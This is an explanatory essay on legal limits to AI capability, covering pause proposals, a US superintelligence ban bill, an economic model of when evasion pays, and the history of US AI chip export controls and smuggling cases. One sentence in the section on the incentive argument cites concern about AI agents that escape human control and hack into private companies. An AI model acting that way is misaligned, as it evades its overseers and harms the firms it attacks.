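# Limits on AI capability and the incentive to evade them

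## Why a limit on AI capability may be evaded, and how to tell whether it still works

A capability limit is a legal rule that bars an actor (a person, company or country) from building, buying or using technology above a stated level. States have placed such limits on encryption software, fast computers, warships and nuclear technology, and the United States now places one on the export of chips for advanced AI. Any limit that has an effect leaves a capability gap, the difference between the best capability the law permits an actor and the best that is technically available.

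Critics argue that because closing the gap brings money or power, somebody will pay to close it, and the restricted work will move to smugglers, countries without the rule, or laboratories that no regulator visits. Defenders mostly accept that some people will evade limits, but claim that an imperfect limit can still slow proliferation, the spread of a capability to more actors, and that the time gained is worth having. Which side is right varies from limit to limit, depending on how much of the activity moves elsewhere and how much more dangerous it becomes there.

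### What a law can limit

Developing an advanced AI model requires specialised chips, a long computation on them, and research into better methods. A limit on inputs restricts the sale of chips or caps training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, uses a measure of chip speed called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need an export licence.

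Chips and calculations stand in for AI capability because regulators can count them. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the largest models, concedes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that a cap on capability itself is tricky to enforce, since it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Anthony Aguirre, who proposes hard caps on the computation for both training and running AI, acknowledges in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Either proxy can fail. For example, if researchers find a more efficient training method, a model under the cap may do what only a model over it could do before.

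Other rules govern access to the finished model rather than its development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in the US Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Copying makes such rules hard to enforce. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and no regulator can recall the copies. Even if a model stays on its owner's servers, a developer can copy some of its capability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one.

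Legislators can also forbid the development of superintelligence itself, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed for the United States in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It adds a further category for AI capable enough to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. The bill was still in committee in November, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. A limit based on capability addresses the danger most directly but is the hardest to measure. An inspector can count the chips in a data center, but even a system's developers may not know what it could do after an easy modification.

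People can get round a limit through evasion, avoidance or substitution, but only evasion involves breaking it. Evasion is breaking a limit in secret, for example by smuggling. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, mention allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. Avoidance is staying within the letter of a limit while defeating its purpose, as when a developer keeps a model just under a threshold and makes it stronger in a way the threshold does not measure. Substitution is getting a similar capability from a source or method that the limit does not cover.

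A 2026 commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that US chip controls led to large-scale substitution. It cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to different models. Chinese open-weight models there rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures show that customers switched, but not that the controls were the reason, since a capable model at a fraction of the cost would have drawn users anyway.

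### The argument that a gap pays for evasion

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate in which nearly everyone thought AI was dangerous but participants disagreed about whether a pause would help. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would push capabilities research underground and into countries with looser rules. She expected illegal laboratories to operate inside the pausing countries using hardware abroad, and the least cautious researchers to join foreign employers, many without leaving home. She also expected governments outside the pause to court investment while they had the chance, and legal laboratories to look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

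Running an illegal laboratory is evasion and using a loophole is avoidance, while a researcher who takes a job abroad may have broken no law. Belrose said explicitly that she was describing a pause without full international backing, the only kind she thought realistic, and that parts of her picture were probably wrong. Later versions of the argument leave out these qualifications. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* says that "If ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it", where ASI is artificial superintelligence and the outlaws are criminal and terrorist groups. Such groups are the least plausible developers as long as training a leading model takes an enormous number of scarce chips.

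The argument has four premises: capability is valuable, a limit creates a gap between what is allowed and what is possible, this gap gives people an incentive to evade the limit, and those who evade it are less careful and harder to watch than those who obey it.

Few dispute that greater capability is valuable to an AI developer. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, says his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He says that whoever has the strongest model when an industry-wide freeze begins would dominate the market. Six months of progress would therefore be valuable to a developer in his institute's position, but a freeze would stop it from making that progress legally.

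That a limit opens a gap is true by definition once the limit binds. How wide the gap gets is another matter, and it rarely stays the same. Belrose, in a passage that PauseAI quotes and calls a serious concern, assumed that the performance of AI chips per dollar would go on doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. Ten years is four doublings, a factor of sixteen. If a cap on training compute stands still for those ten years, the forbidden models get better and cheaper while the permitted ones are stuck. (The unused improvement is also what people in this debate call an overhang, chips or methods that accumulate during a pause and could allow a sudden jump when it ends.)

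PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, accepts that the potential benefits of AI are so large that a rogue state might develop it in secret. Its *Building the Pause Button* says the group does not expect any single country to manage a pause, because the economic incentives are too strong.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one holds back the wrong firms and leaves development to more careless ones. This inference is reasonable, but it isn't based on observing the firms that would be left. A company that relocates may take its safety staff along. Whether evaders would be more careless also depends on how careful lawful developers are. NPR reports mounting concern in Washington about AI agents that escape human control and hack into private companies, and with no ban in force, those agents come from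 legal laboratories.

So every part of the argument except the existence of the gap is empirical. The evidence is good for the value of capability, patchy for the amount of evasion, and thinnest for the difference in care. Without that last premise, evasion would not be a reason against having the limit.

### The reply from advocates of a pause

PauseAI's answer concerns both hardware and motive. On hardware, it says that governments can detect large-scale development by tracking sales of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI training runs), and that large clusters are hard to hide because they need so much energy and such specialised buildings. It believes the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply chain tightly enough to keep the chips from uncooperative states. It thinks non-state actors are unlikely to gather enough chips in secret to build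 a given system until at least a decade after the big companies could.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that calls for a worldwide ban, argues that states could find every relevant site as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips and draw as much power as a small city, usually through overhead lines. A site inside a mountain would still need the power, and the article roughly calculates that running 200,000 chips on diesel generators would burn about twenty tank trucks of fuel a day.

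Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch AI has no power to inspect anything, so a government could presumably trace more. But at least hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner, and knowing who owns a chip does not always tell an inspector where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten looked at the tasks of watching chips already under control, keeping new chips from slipping away, and finding hidden ones. Finding hidden chips is the first of these to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. They considered only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial friction that a real inspectorate would meet. The hardware reply therefore looks strong for today's largest training runs but gets weaker with every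 gain in efficiency.

The other half of the reply is that a ban takes away the business incentive. A company cannot advertise a model that it is a crime to own, and investors will not put billions into one. *Why a research ban?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar case that a law against publishing clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations" and cut off funding for the rest. The number is a guess, and the page allows that an underground network might survive. The point about motive is still fair, but it holds only where the ban reaches customers as well as the developer. A country under export controls can use smuggled chips to build products and sell them openly at home, and a government that wants AI for its army has a motive that doesn't depend on sales.

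Belrose and PauseAI both expect a pause in one country to shift AI development to others. PauseAI concludes that the pause must come by treaty, enforced by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. Belrose thought such a treaty was unlikely, and would be dangerous because of the power needed to enforce it.

### When evasion pays

Economists have had a tool for the incentive to break a rule since the 1960s. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968, treats the offender as somebody making an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, counts the essay among the first papers to apply economics to crime and law enforcement. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

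EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms and U the person's utility function. For an actor who is indifferent to risk, U is a straight line and the expression comes down to Y − p × f. To apply it to a capability limit, split Y into the value of closing the gap, V, and the extra cost of doing so in secret, C. Write F for the penalty and read p as the chance of detection. The actor evades when

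V > C + p × F

V counts only what evasion adds to the best lawful option.

In a hypothetical case, a firm would earn $100 million more from a forbidden model than from the best permitted one. Secrecy would add $40 million to its costs, and it would face a 20 per cent chance of detection and a penalty equivalent to $500 million. The expected cost of evasion, in millions of dollars, is 40 + 0.2 × 500 = 140, which is more than the gain, so the firm obeys. If the technology then advances while the limit stays the same, and the forbidden model becomes worth $200 million more than the permitted one, the firm evades the limit even though enforcement has not weakened.

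| Invented case ($ million) | Value of gap | Extra cost | Chance of detection | Penalty | Cost plus expected penalty | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New limit | 100 | 40 | 20% | 500 | 140 | obeys |
| Wider gap | 200 | 40 | 20% | 500 | 140 | evades |
| Wider gap, detection doubled | 200 | 40 | 40% | 500 | 240 | obeys |
| Original gap, cheaper chips, smaller sites | 100 | 20 | 10% | 500 | 70 | evades |

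The last row is the hardest for defenders of a limit, because evasion becomes worthwhile even though the gap has not widened. Better hardware has made secrecy easier and detection less likely. In practice, the gap would tend to widen at the same time. Aguirre expects his own caps to become harder to maintain for this kind of reason, and If Anyone Builds It says that stopping AI development gets harder every month.

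Legislators control the penalty most directly. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or circumvent the proposed ban, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Severe penalties may deter less than they seem to. Becker shows that equal percentage increases in the probability of conviction and the severity of punishment deter equally only when the offender is indifferent to risk, and the studies of American felonies he cites usually found that the probability of conviction had the larger effect. Whether executives respond the same way is an open question. A penalty also deters a firm less if the firm expects to close, because it has little left to forfeit. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, tells NPR that rivals locked out of a market can sell themselves to the incumbent or go out of business.

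Making the firm forfeit its gain would deter evasion more, at least in theory. The simple condition assumes that the firm keeps V even when the authorities catch it. Suppose V reaches $1,000 million, with the cost and penalty as at the start. Evasion would then cost the firm only $540 million even if it were certain to be caught, so it would still evade. If detection also means losing the gain, the condition becomes (1 − p) × V > C + p × F, and any chance of detection above 64 per cent deters the firm. The Sanders-Casar bill includes forfeiture of assets and intellectual property, as Tom's Guide notes. However, trained parameters are easy to copy, so seizing them may not take the capability away.

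Becker's condition also implies that better legal opportunities reduce the incentive to offend. A limit that allows licensed exceptions, such as the approved training runs that PauseAI would allow, should therefore provoke less evasion than a flat prohibition at the same level.

The formula fits states less well. No court can imprison a country, so F has to mean sanctions or force. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* imagines a coalition of major powers that treats any attempt at superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives, and doubts that even a sceptical leader would test the coalition. It also argues that V would collapse for any government that came to see superintelligence as fatal to itself. Much of the disagreement over bans is about V, because critics of a ban see superintelligence as the most useful invention in history, while supporters give it a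 negative value.

### Whether risk falls or moves

Because catching offenders costs money, Becker asked how many offences a society should permit. A capability limit should be judged the same way. Some evasion is to be expected, so finding some does not settle whether the limit works. That depends on whether total risk is lower with the limit than without it.

The following test is simple arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose a limit ends all 100 units of a dangerous activity where the law applies, and each unit carried one unit of risk. If a share d of the activity reappears elsewhere, and each displaced unit is k times as dangerous as before, the risk is now 100 × d × k. Risk has therefore fallen only if d × k is below 1.

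If d = 0.3 and k = 2, the product is 0.6 and risk falls by 40 per cent. If k is 4 instead, the product is 1.2 and risk rises by 20 per cent, even though 70 per cent of the activity has stopped. The break-even value of k is 1 divided by d, or a little over 3 here. If a tenth of the activity moves, the evaders have to be ten times as dangerous before the limit does harm. The guess of 99.9 per cent deterrence would put the break-even at 1,000 if the remaining 0.1 per cent of people did 0.1 per cent of the work. They might do much more than that if one of them had government backing.

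d counts only the extra AI development that a limit causes elsewhere. This includes the work of engineers who move, the investment that follows them, and any programme that a foreign government starts because it sees an opening. If the opening is attractive enough, the extra development could exceed what the limit removed, and d would be above 1. Chinese work that would go ahead with or without an American ban does not count towards d. It limits how much good the ban can do, but it does not make the ban raise the total. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, raises this kind of work as an objection in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), where he argues that China will not stop developing advanced AI because the United States does, and that the underlying risks would remain.

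The test doesn't count the costs of enforcement or the lost medical and economic benefits that Castro also complains about. It also adds up risks as if they were independent, which is acceptable while each project has a small chance of disaster. If the danger comes from the first actor to cross some threshold, a better measure is how many years the limit delays that crossing and who is in the lead by then.

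No one can observe k directly, and d is hard to observe because evaders hide. Prosecutions give only a lower bound on d. Older limits on other technologies are useful because enough time has passed to see where the activity went. We can compare them with limits on AI and with each other by asking four questions.

1. What was limited? A rule on chips, a rule on access and a rule on development fail in different ways, and a rule on a proxy can succeed on its own terms while the capability spreads.
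2. What gap opened? This means its width, its value to the actors on the wrong side of it, and whether it grew while the limit stood.
3. Who got round it, and how much? A few smugglers and a national programme may both count as evasion, but they give very different values of d. Avoidance and substitution belong in the count as well.
4. What happened to the total? The comparison is with the risk that would have existed without the limit, including any delay that the limit bought and any loss of care or visibility in the part that moved.

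## US limits on AI chips for China

In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for selling the fastest AI chips to China, and it expected to refuse most applications. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, legally avoided the limit by designing new chips that fell just outside it. Large-scale smuggling seems to have started about a year later, after the US government had restricted the first of those chips as well.

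### The 2022 rule and the chips built to fit it

BIS (2022) announced that it would review most license applications under a presumption of denial. Its rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with American software or technology. Without that provision, the rule would have missed most of the chips it was meant to restrict, because TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the great majority of Nvidia's AI chips.

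A chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions at once, as Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain. It had to have a TPP of at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The formula for TPP is

TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak, and b is the number of bits in each number it works on. (The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations.) A chip that performs 300 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. If a chip can work with numbers of several sizes, BIS takes the highest score.

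The law firm Covington (2022) notes that the rule's 600-gigabyte limit excludes traffic with volatile memory, which holds a model while the chip is using it. BIS had therefore not limited how fast a chip could exchange data with its memory.

A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could keep the full calculating speed by slowing the links between chips. It did this with the A800 and H800, versions of the restricted A100 and H100 made for the Chinese market. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon as basically identical to the originals. Slower links hinder training, because a large model is trained on many chips that constantly exchange results. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes BIS as believing that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

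### The 2023 revision and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on link speed, which Nvidia had designed around, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more, which means its area is about 270 square millimetres or less.

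CSET suspects that officials were worried about Chinese companies training large models on greater numbers of weaker chips. A low TPP threshold alone would have caught old chips and gaming cards that the government did not want to restrict. Density separates efficient new designs from those older chips and gaming cards. In its summary, BIS describes the density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds". BIS put lighter requirements on chips just below the thresholds and on the fastest gaming cards. It also extended the controls to 43 more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, since chips might otherwise reach China through a third country or a foreign subsidiary.

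Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, this time had reduced calculating speed but kept fast memory and links. Memory speed matters a lot when a model is answering users, because the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory as it produces text. In 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, but the restriction doesn't apply to memory packaged with a processor in a finished AI chip. Nvidia could therefore sell China, as part of the H20, a kind of memory that suppliers could not freely sell there separately.

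On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence. Nvidia informed investors that the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. These were the features that made the H20 attractive, and BIS had stopped limiting interconnect bandwidth eighteen months earlier. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for that quarter, and a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments as demand fell. But in late July, according to Fortune (2025), the Trump administration signalled as part of a trade truce that it might allow H20 sales.

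In December 2025 President Trump went further and cleared Nvidia's H200, a far stronger chip, on condition that the US government receive 25 per cent of the sales. In January 2026 a BIS rule moved the H200 and AMD's MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), an exporter must show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own users. The chips must also be independently tested in the United States. These conditions concern the sale and the buyer, whereas the earlier rules mostly concerned the chip.

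| Date | What the US limited | What it left free | Chip concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Calculating speed and link speed, where both were high | Full calculating speed on a chip with slower links; memory speed | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | Calculating speed, in total and per unit of area | Link speed; memory speed in a finished chip | H20 |
| April 2025 | Memory speed and link speed at the H20's level | Chips with slower memory and links that also met the 2023 limits | H20 |
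| January 2026 | The terms of each sale | The H200's full speed, once BIS grants a licence | H200 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues measure the capability gap by comparing the B300, the best Nvidia chip available in the United States, with the best one that could be exported to China. Under the thresholds in force in 2025, the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the best exportable chip, the H20. Allowing H200 exports cuts the ratio to 3.54, the same as if the 2022 rule had never changed. Per dollar, the B300 provided 5.16 times as much TPP as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200.

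These ratios leave out memory, where the H20 was strong, so they overstate the disadvantage for a buyer who wants to run finished models. They also compare single chips, and a buyer with enough money and electricity can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The direction of each change is still clear. BIS greatly widened the gap in 2023, American chips then improved while the threshold stayed the same, and the H200 decision closed most of the gap, at least on paper.

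### What the licences have supplied

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. BIS issued these approvals between December 2025 and May 2026.

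The BIS tables, dated 11 May 2026, list these transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Tencent and ByteDance, with their subsidiaries, could each buy a combined 150,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, and Alibaba could buy 75,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* describes what happened after the approvals. Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since said that it has stopped shipping H200s to China. Nobody has published a count of the chips that arrived, but given these reports, the number was probably small.

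China's own restrictions may partly explain why its legal imports are low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions that after the US lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. A licence from BIS therefore does not guarantee a sale.

The disclosure also caused a dispute about who was getting the chips. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which account for over 30 per cent of the approved total, are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, called this "astonishing". The committee also says, based on its reading of the applications, that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts to facilitate its sales. Nvidia says the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

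### The smuggling cases

In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that only hundreds of restricted chips, or at most a few thousand, would reach China that year (CNAS 2023). The analyst Gregory Allen said in written testimony to a House committee that he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. His industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. In mid-2024 journalists at The Information spoke to people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

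The timing of the smuggling fits the incentive argument fairly well. Until October 2023, a Chinese company could legally buy an H800, which was nearly as good as the banned H100, so it had little to gain from smuggling. After BIS restricted the H800, the best legal chip was much slower, and a smuggled H100 became much more valuable. But the supply of H100s was also growing in those months, which gave smugglers more to divert, and reporters had begun to look harder for smuggling.

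The largest prosecution concerns servers from an American manufacturer that prosecutors do not name, widely thought to be Super Micro Computer of California. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went on to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They believe most of the rest also went to China, but have given a precise figure only for those weeks.

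Ting-Wei Sun, a Super Micro contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. According to the indictment, he helped deceive a Commerce Department official who came to inspect servers that were already in China. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges against him (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). A third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men.

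The Earthmade case is at an earlier stage. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on securing chips against trafficking, federal authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork. Some contained RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 cards, which Nvidia sells for gaming, so demand extended beyond the chips that train the largest models.

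The authorities have announced no charges against Megaspeed, the data-centre company in Singapore, but it is suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China because many of the chips it reportedly imported are unaccounted for. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or some may be somewhere that Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

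On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, the register of companies that need a licence to receive American technology (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also named six other entities and cited a "significant risk" of diversion, a lower standard than proof that diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A criminal investigation was still open when BIS announced the listing, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

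The effect of the listing is in dispute. McGuire points out that BIS left off a footnote that it has used for Chinese companies to extend a ban to goods made abroad with American technology. He therefore thinks the listing hardly affects chips from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever TSMC or anyone else makes them, and that BIS will now presume against granting Megaspeed any licence. If that is right, the listing leaves a gap only for weaker chips.

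| Case | Scale | Status, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one fugitive |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million, alleged | Owner arrested on an indictment |
| Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper) | 1,776 H100 chips believed to have reached China | Plea deal |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for, according to press reports | Entity List; criminal investigation open; company denies wrongdoing |

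### How researchers estimate the total

Court cases reveal only the smuggling that someone noticed. CNAS (2025) tried to estimate the rest with a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied 10 per cent of China's computing capacity for training that year (the range was 1 to 40 per cent) and 6 per cent of its capacity for running models.

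In April 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate, covering everything up to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's H100-equivalents as its peak speed on 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year and added an allowance for buyers who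 don't use a vendor, which gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI gave more weight to the first estimate.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI allows for rates across that span. Its central guess of about 25 per cent relies on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. The number of vendors is no more certain. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 vendors each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

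The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the export side of Epoch AI's table. If the missing Megaspeed chips are found in a warehouse, that side of the estimate will fall substantially.

The agreement between different estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because some of them share a source. ChinaTalk published a cumulative figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, but it started from the CNAS number for 2024, and Epoch AI took the vendor half of its model largely from CNAS. Customs data are more independent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling through Malaysia could explain the $3.2 billion difference, although two countries' trade figures often disagree for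 other reasons. At the ratio of dollars to computing power that Epoch AI uses for the Super Micro servers, the difference would amount to roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents through this one route. This makes the very low estimates hard to believe, but it is little help in judging the high ones.

### Smuggled chips beside China's other supply

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of all AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, with a range from about a fifth to more than half. These figures exclude chips outside China that Chinese customers rent, a separate and mostly legal trade.

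For most of the period, legal imports were the larger source. Epoch AI first estimated that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, most of them weakened to comply with the rules, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips. It estimated that only tens of thousands of chips were smuggled that year, well below the 169,000 in its later model. Domestic production could eventually make smuggling unnecessary, but Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a forecast that Huawei's capacity will fall from 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2 per cent in 2027.

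BIS approved the export of 879,000 H200s in about six months. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips amount to very roughly 879,000 H100-equivalents, which is probably more computing power than smugglers had brought into China since the controls began. If exporters had delivered all of the chips, licensing would have done more than smuggling to narrow the gap.

To find the displaced share, we would need to compare the number of chips smuggled in with the number the controls kept out, and no one can observe the second number. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications give a rough idea of demand. The 660,000 smuggled chips would be about a fifth of that, so the limit would increase total risk only if a smuggled chip were more than five times as dangerous as one sold openly. This calculation is crude because the two figures cover different periods, applicants may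 have asked for more chips than they expected to get, and it leaves out rented and Chinese-made chips. Still, a smuggled chip seems unlikely to be five times as dangerous when the buyer is in the same country either way, even if an unknown buyer is harder to monitor.

### What a smuggled chip costs

Dealers in China sell restricted chips fairly openly, since selling them is not a crime there. In the summer of 2025, the Financial Times found traders advertising them on the Chinese social media platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu. In a copy of its report titled *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, one distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said there was no shortage. The $1 billion figure covers about three months, when Nvidia's H20 chip was also off sale.

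Epoch AI estimates that resale prices reach up to one and a half or two times the manufacturer's price, but the premium varies. In one reported set of deals, chips worth about $180 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $230 million, a markup of 28 per cent. In another, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. That left the seller $53 million to cover the costs of secrecy and the risk of punishment. If the chance of detection were one in four and the seller had no other costs, the penalty would have had to be worth more than $212 million to make the deal unattractive. One in four is Epoch AI's guess at the share of all smuggling that is detected, and an individual trader's risk could be very different, especially if the trader lives in China.

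Nvidia calls building data centres from smuggled products a losing proposition, because it provides service and support only for authorised ones. This is partly right. A company that pays double for its chips and has to repair them without the manufacturer's help gets much less for its money than an American competitor, so the controls add heavily to its costs even when they fail to stop it from getting the chips. But buyers kept paying the premium through 2024 and 2025, evidently because many of them thought the chips were worth it, and Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled computing power tripled from one year to the next. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to play down smuggling, since evidence of it strengthens the case for tighter rules on its products.

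### Enforcement and the location of chips

BIS expected the main licence requirements of 2022 to bring it about 1,600 extra applications a year, and it later extended those requirements to dozens more countries. The agency also has to find out where chips go after they are sold, which has involved long delays. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people over exports that allegedly began in October 2022, the month of the first rule. Commerce opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list the following month, but BIS did not add the company to the Entity List for another seventeen months, after it had become the subject of a public scandal.

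The maximum sentence for conspiring to violate the export law is 20 years in prison, so the penalties are already severe on paper. If Becker's evidence on crime also applies to export violations, making detection likelier and quicker would deter more of them than lengthening the sentence.

Several proposals would raise that chance by making chips report their location. *5G CATS* observes that the controls govern sales but do not verify where chips end up, so investigators have had to reconstruct each diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume the ability to check on buyers after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop customers from combining weaker chips or renting strong ones. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

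In one common design for checking a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds cannot be more than about 500 kilometres away. A chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia but never answers in time should be inspected. *5G CATS* proposes tying a chip's authorisation to mobile phone networks instead.

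*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that would require location checks on exported chips. A House committee passed the bill in March 2026. The paper also cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had built its own location software, which suggests that the technical obstacles are modest. In late November 2026, members of Congress were trying to attach export-control bills to the annual defence legislation.

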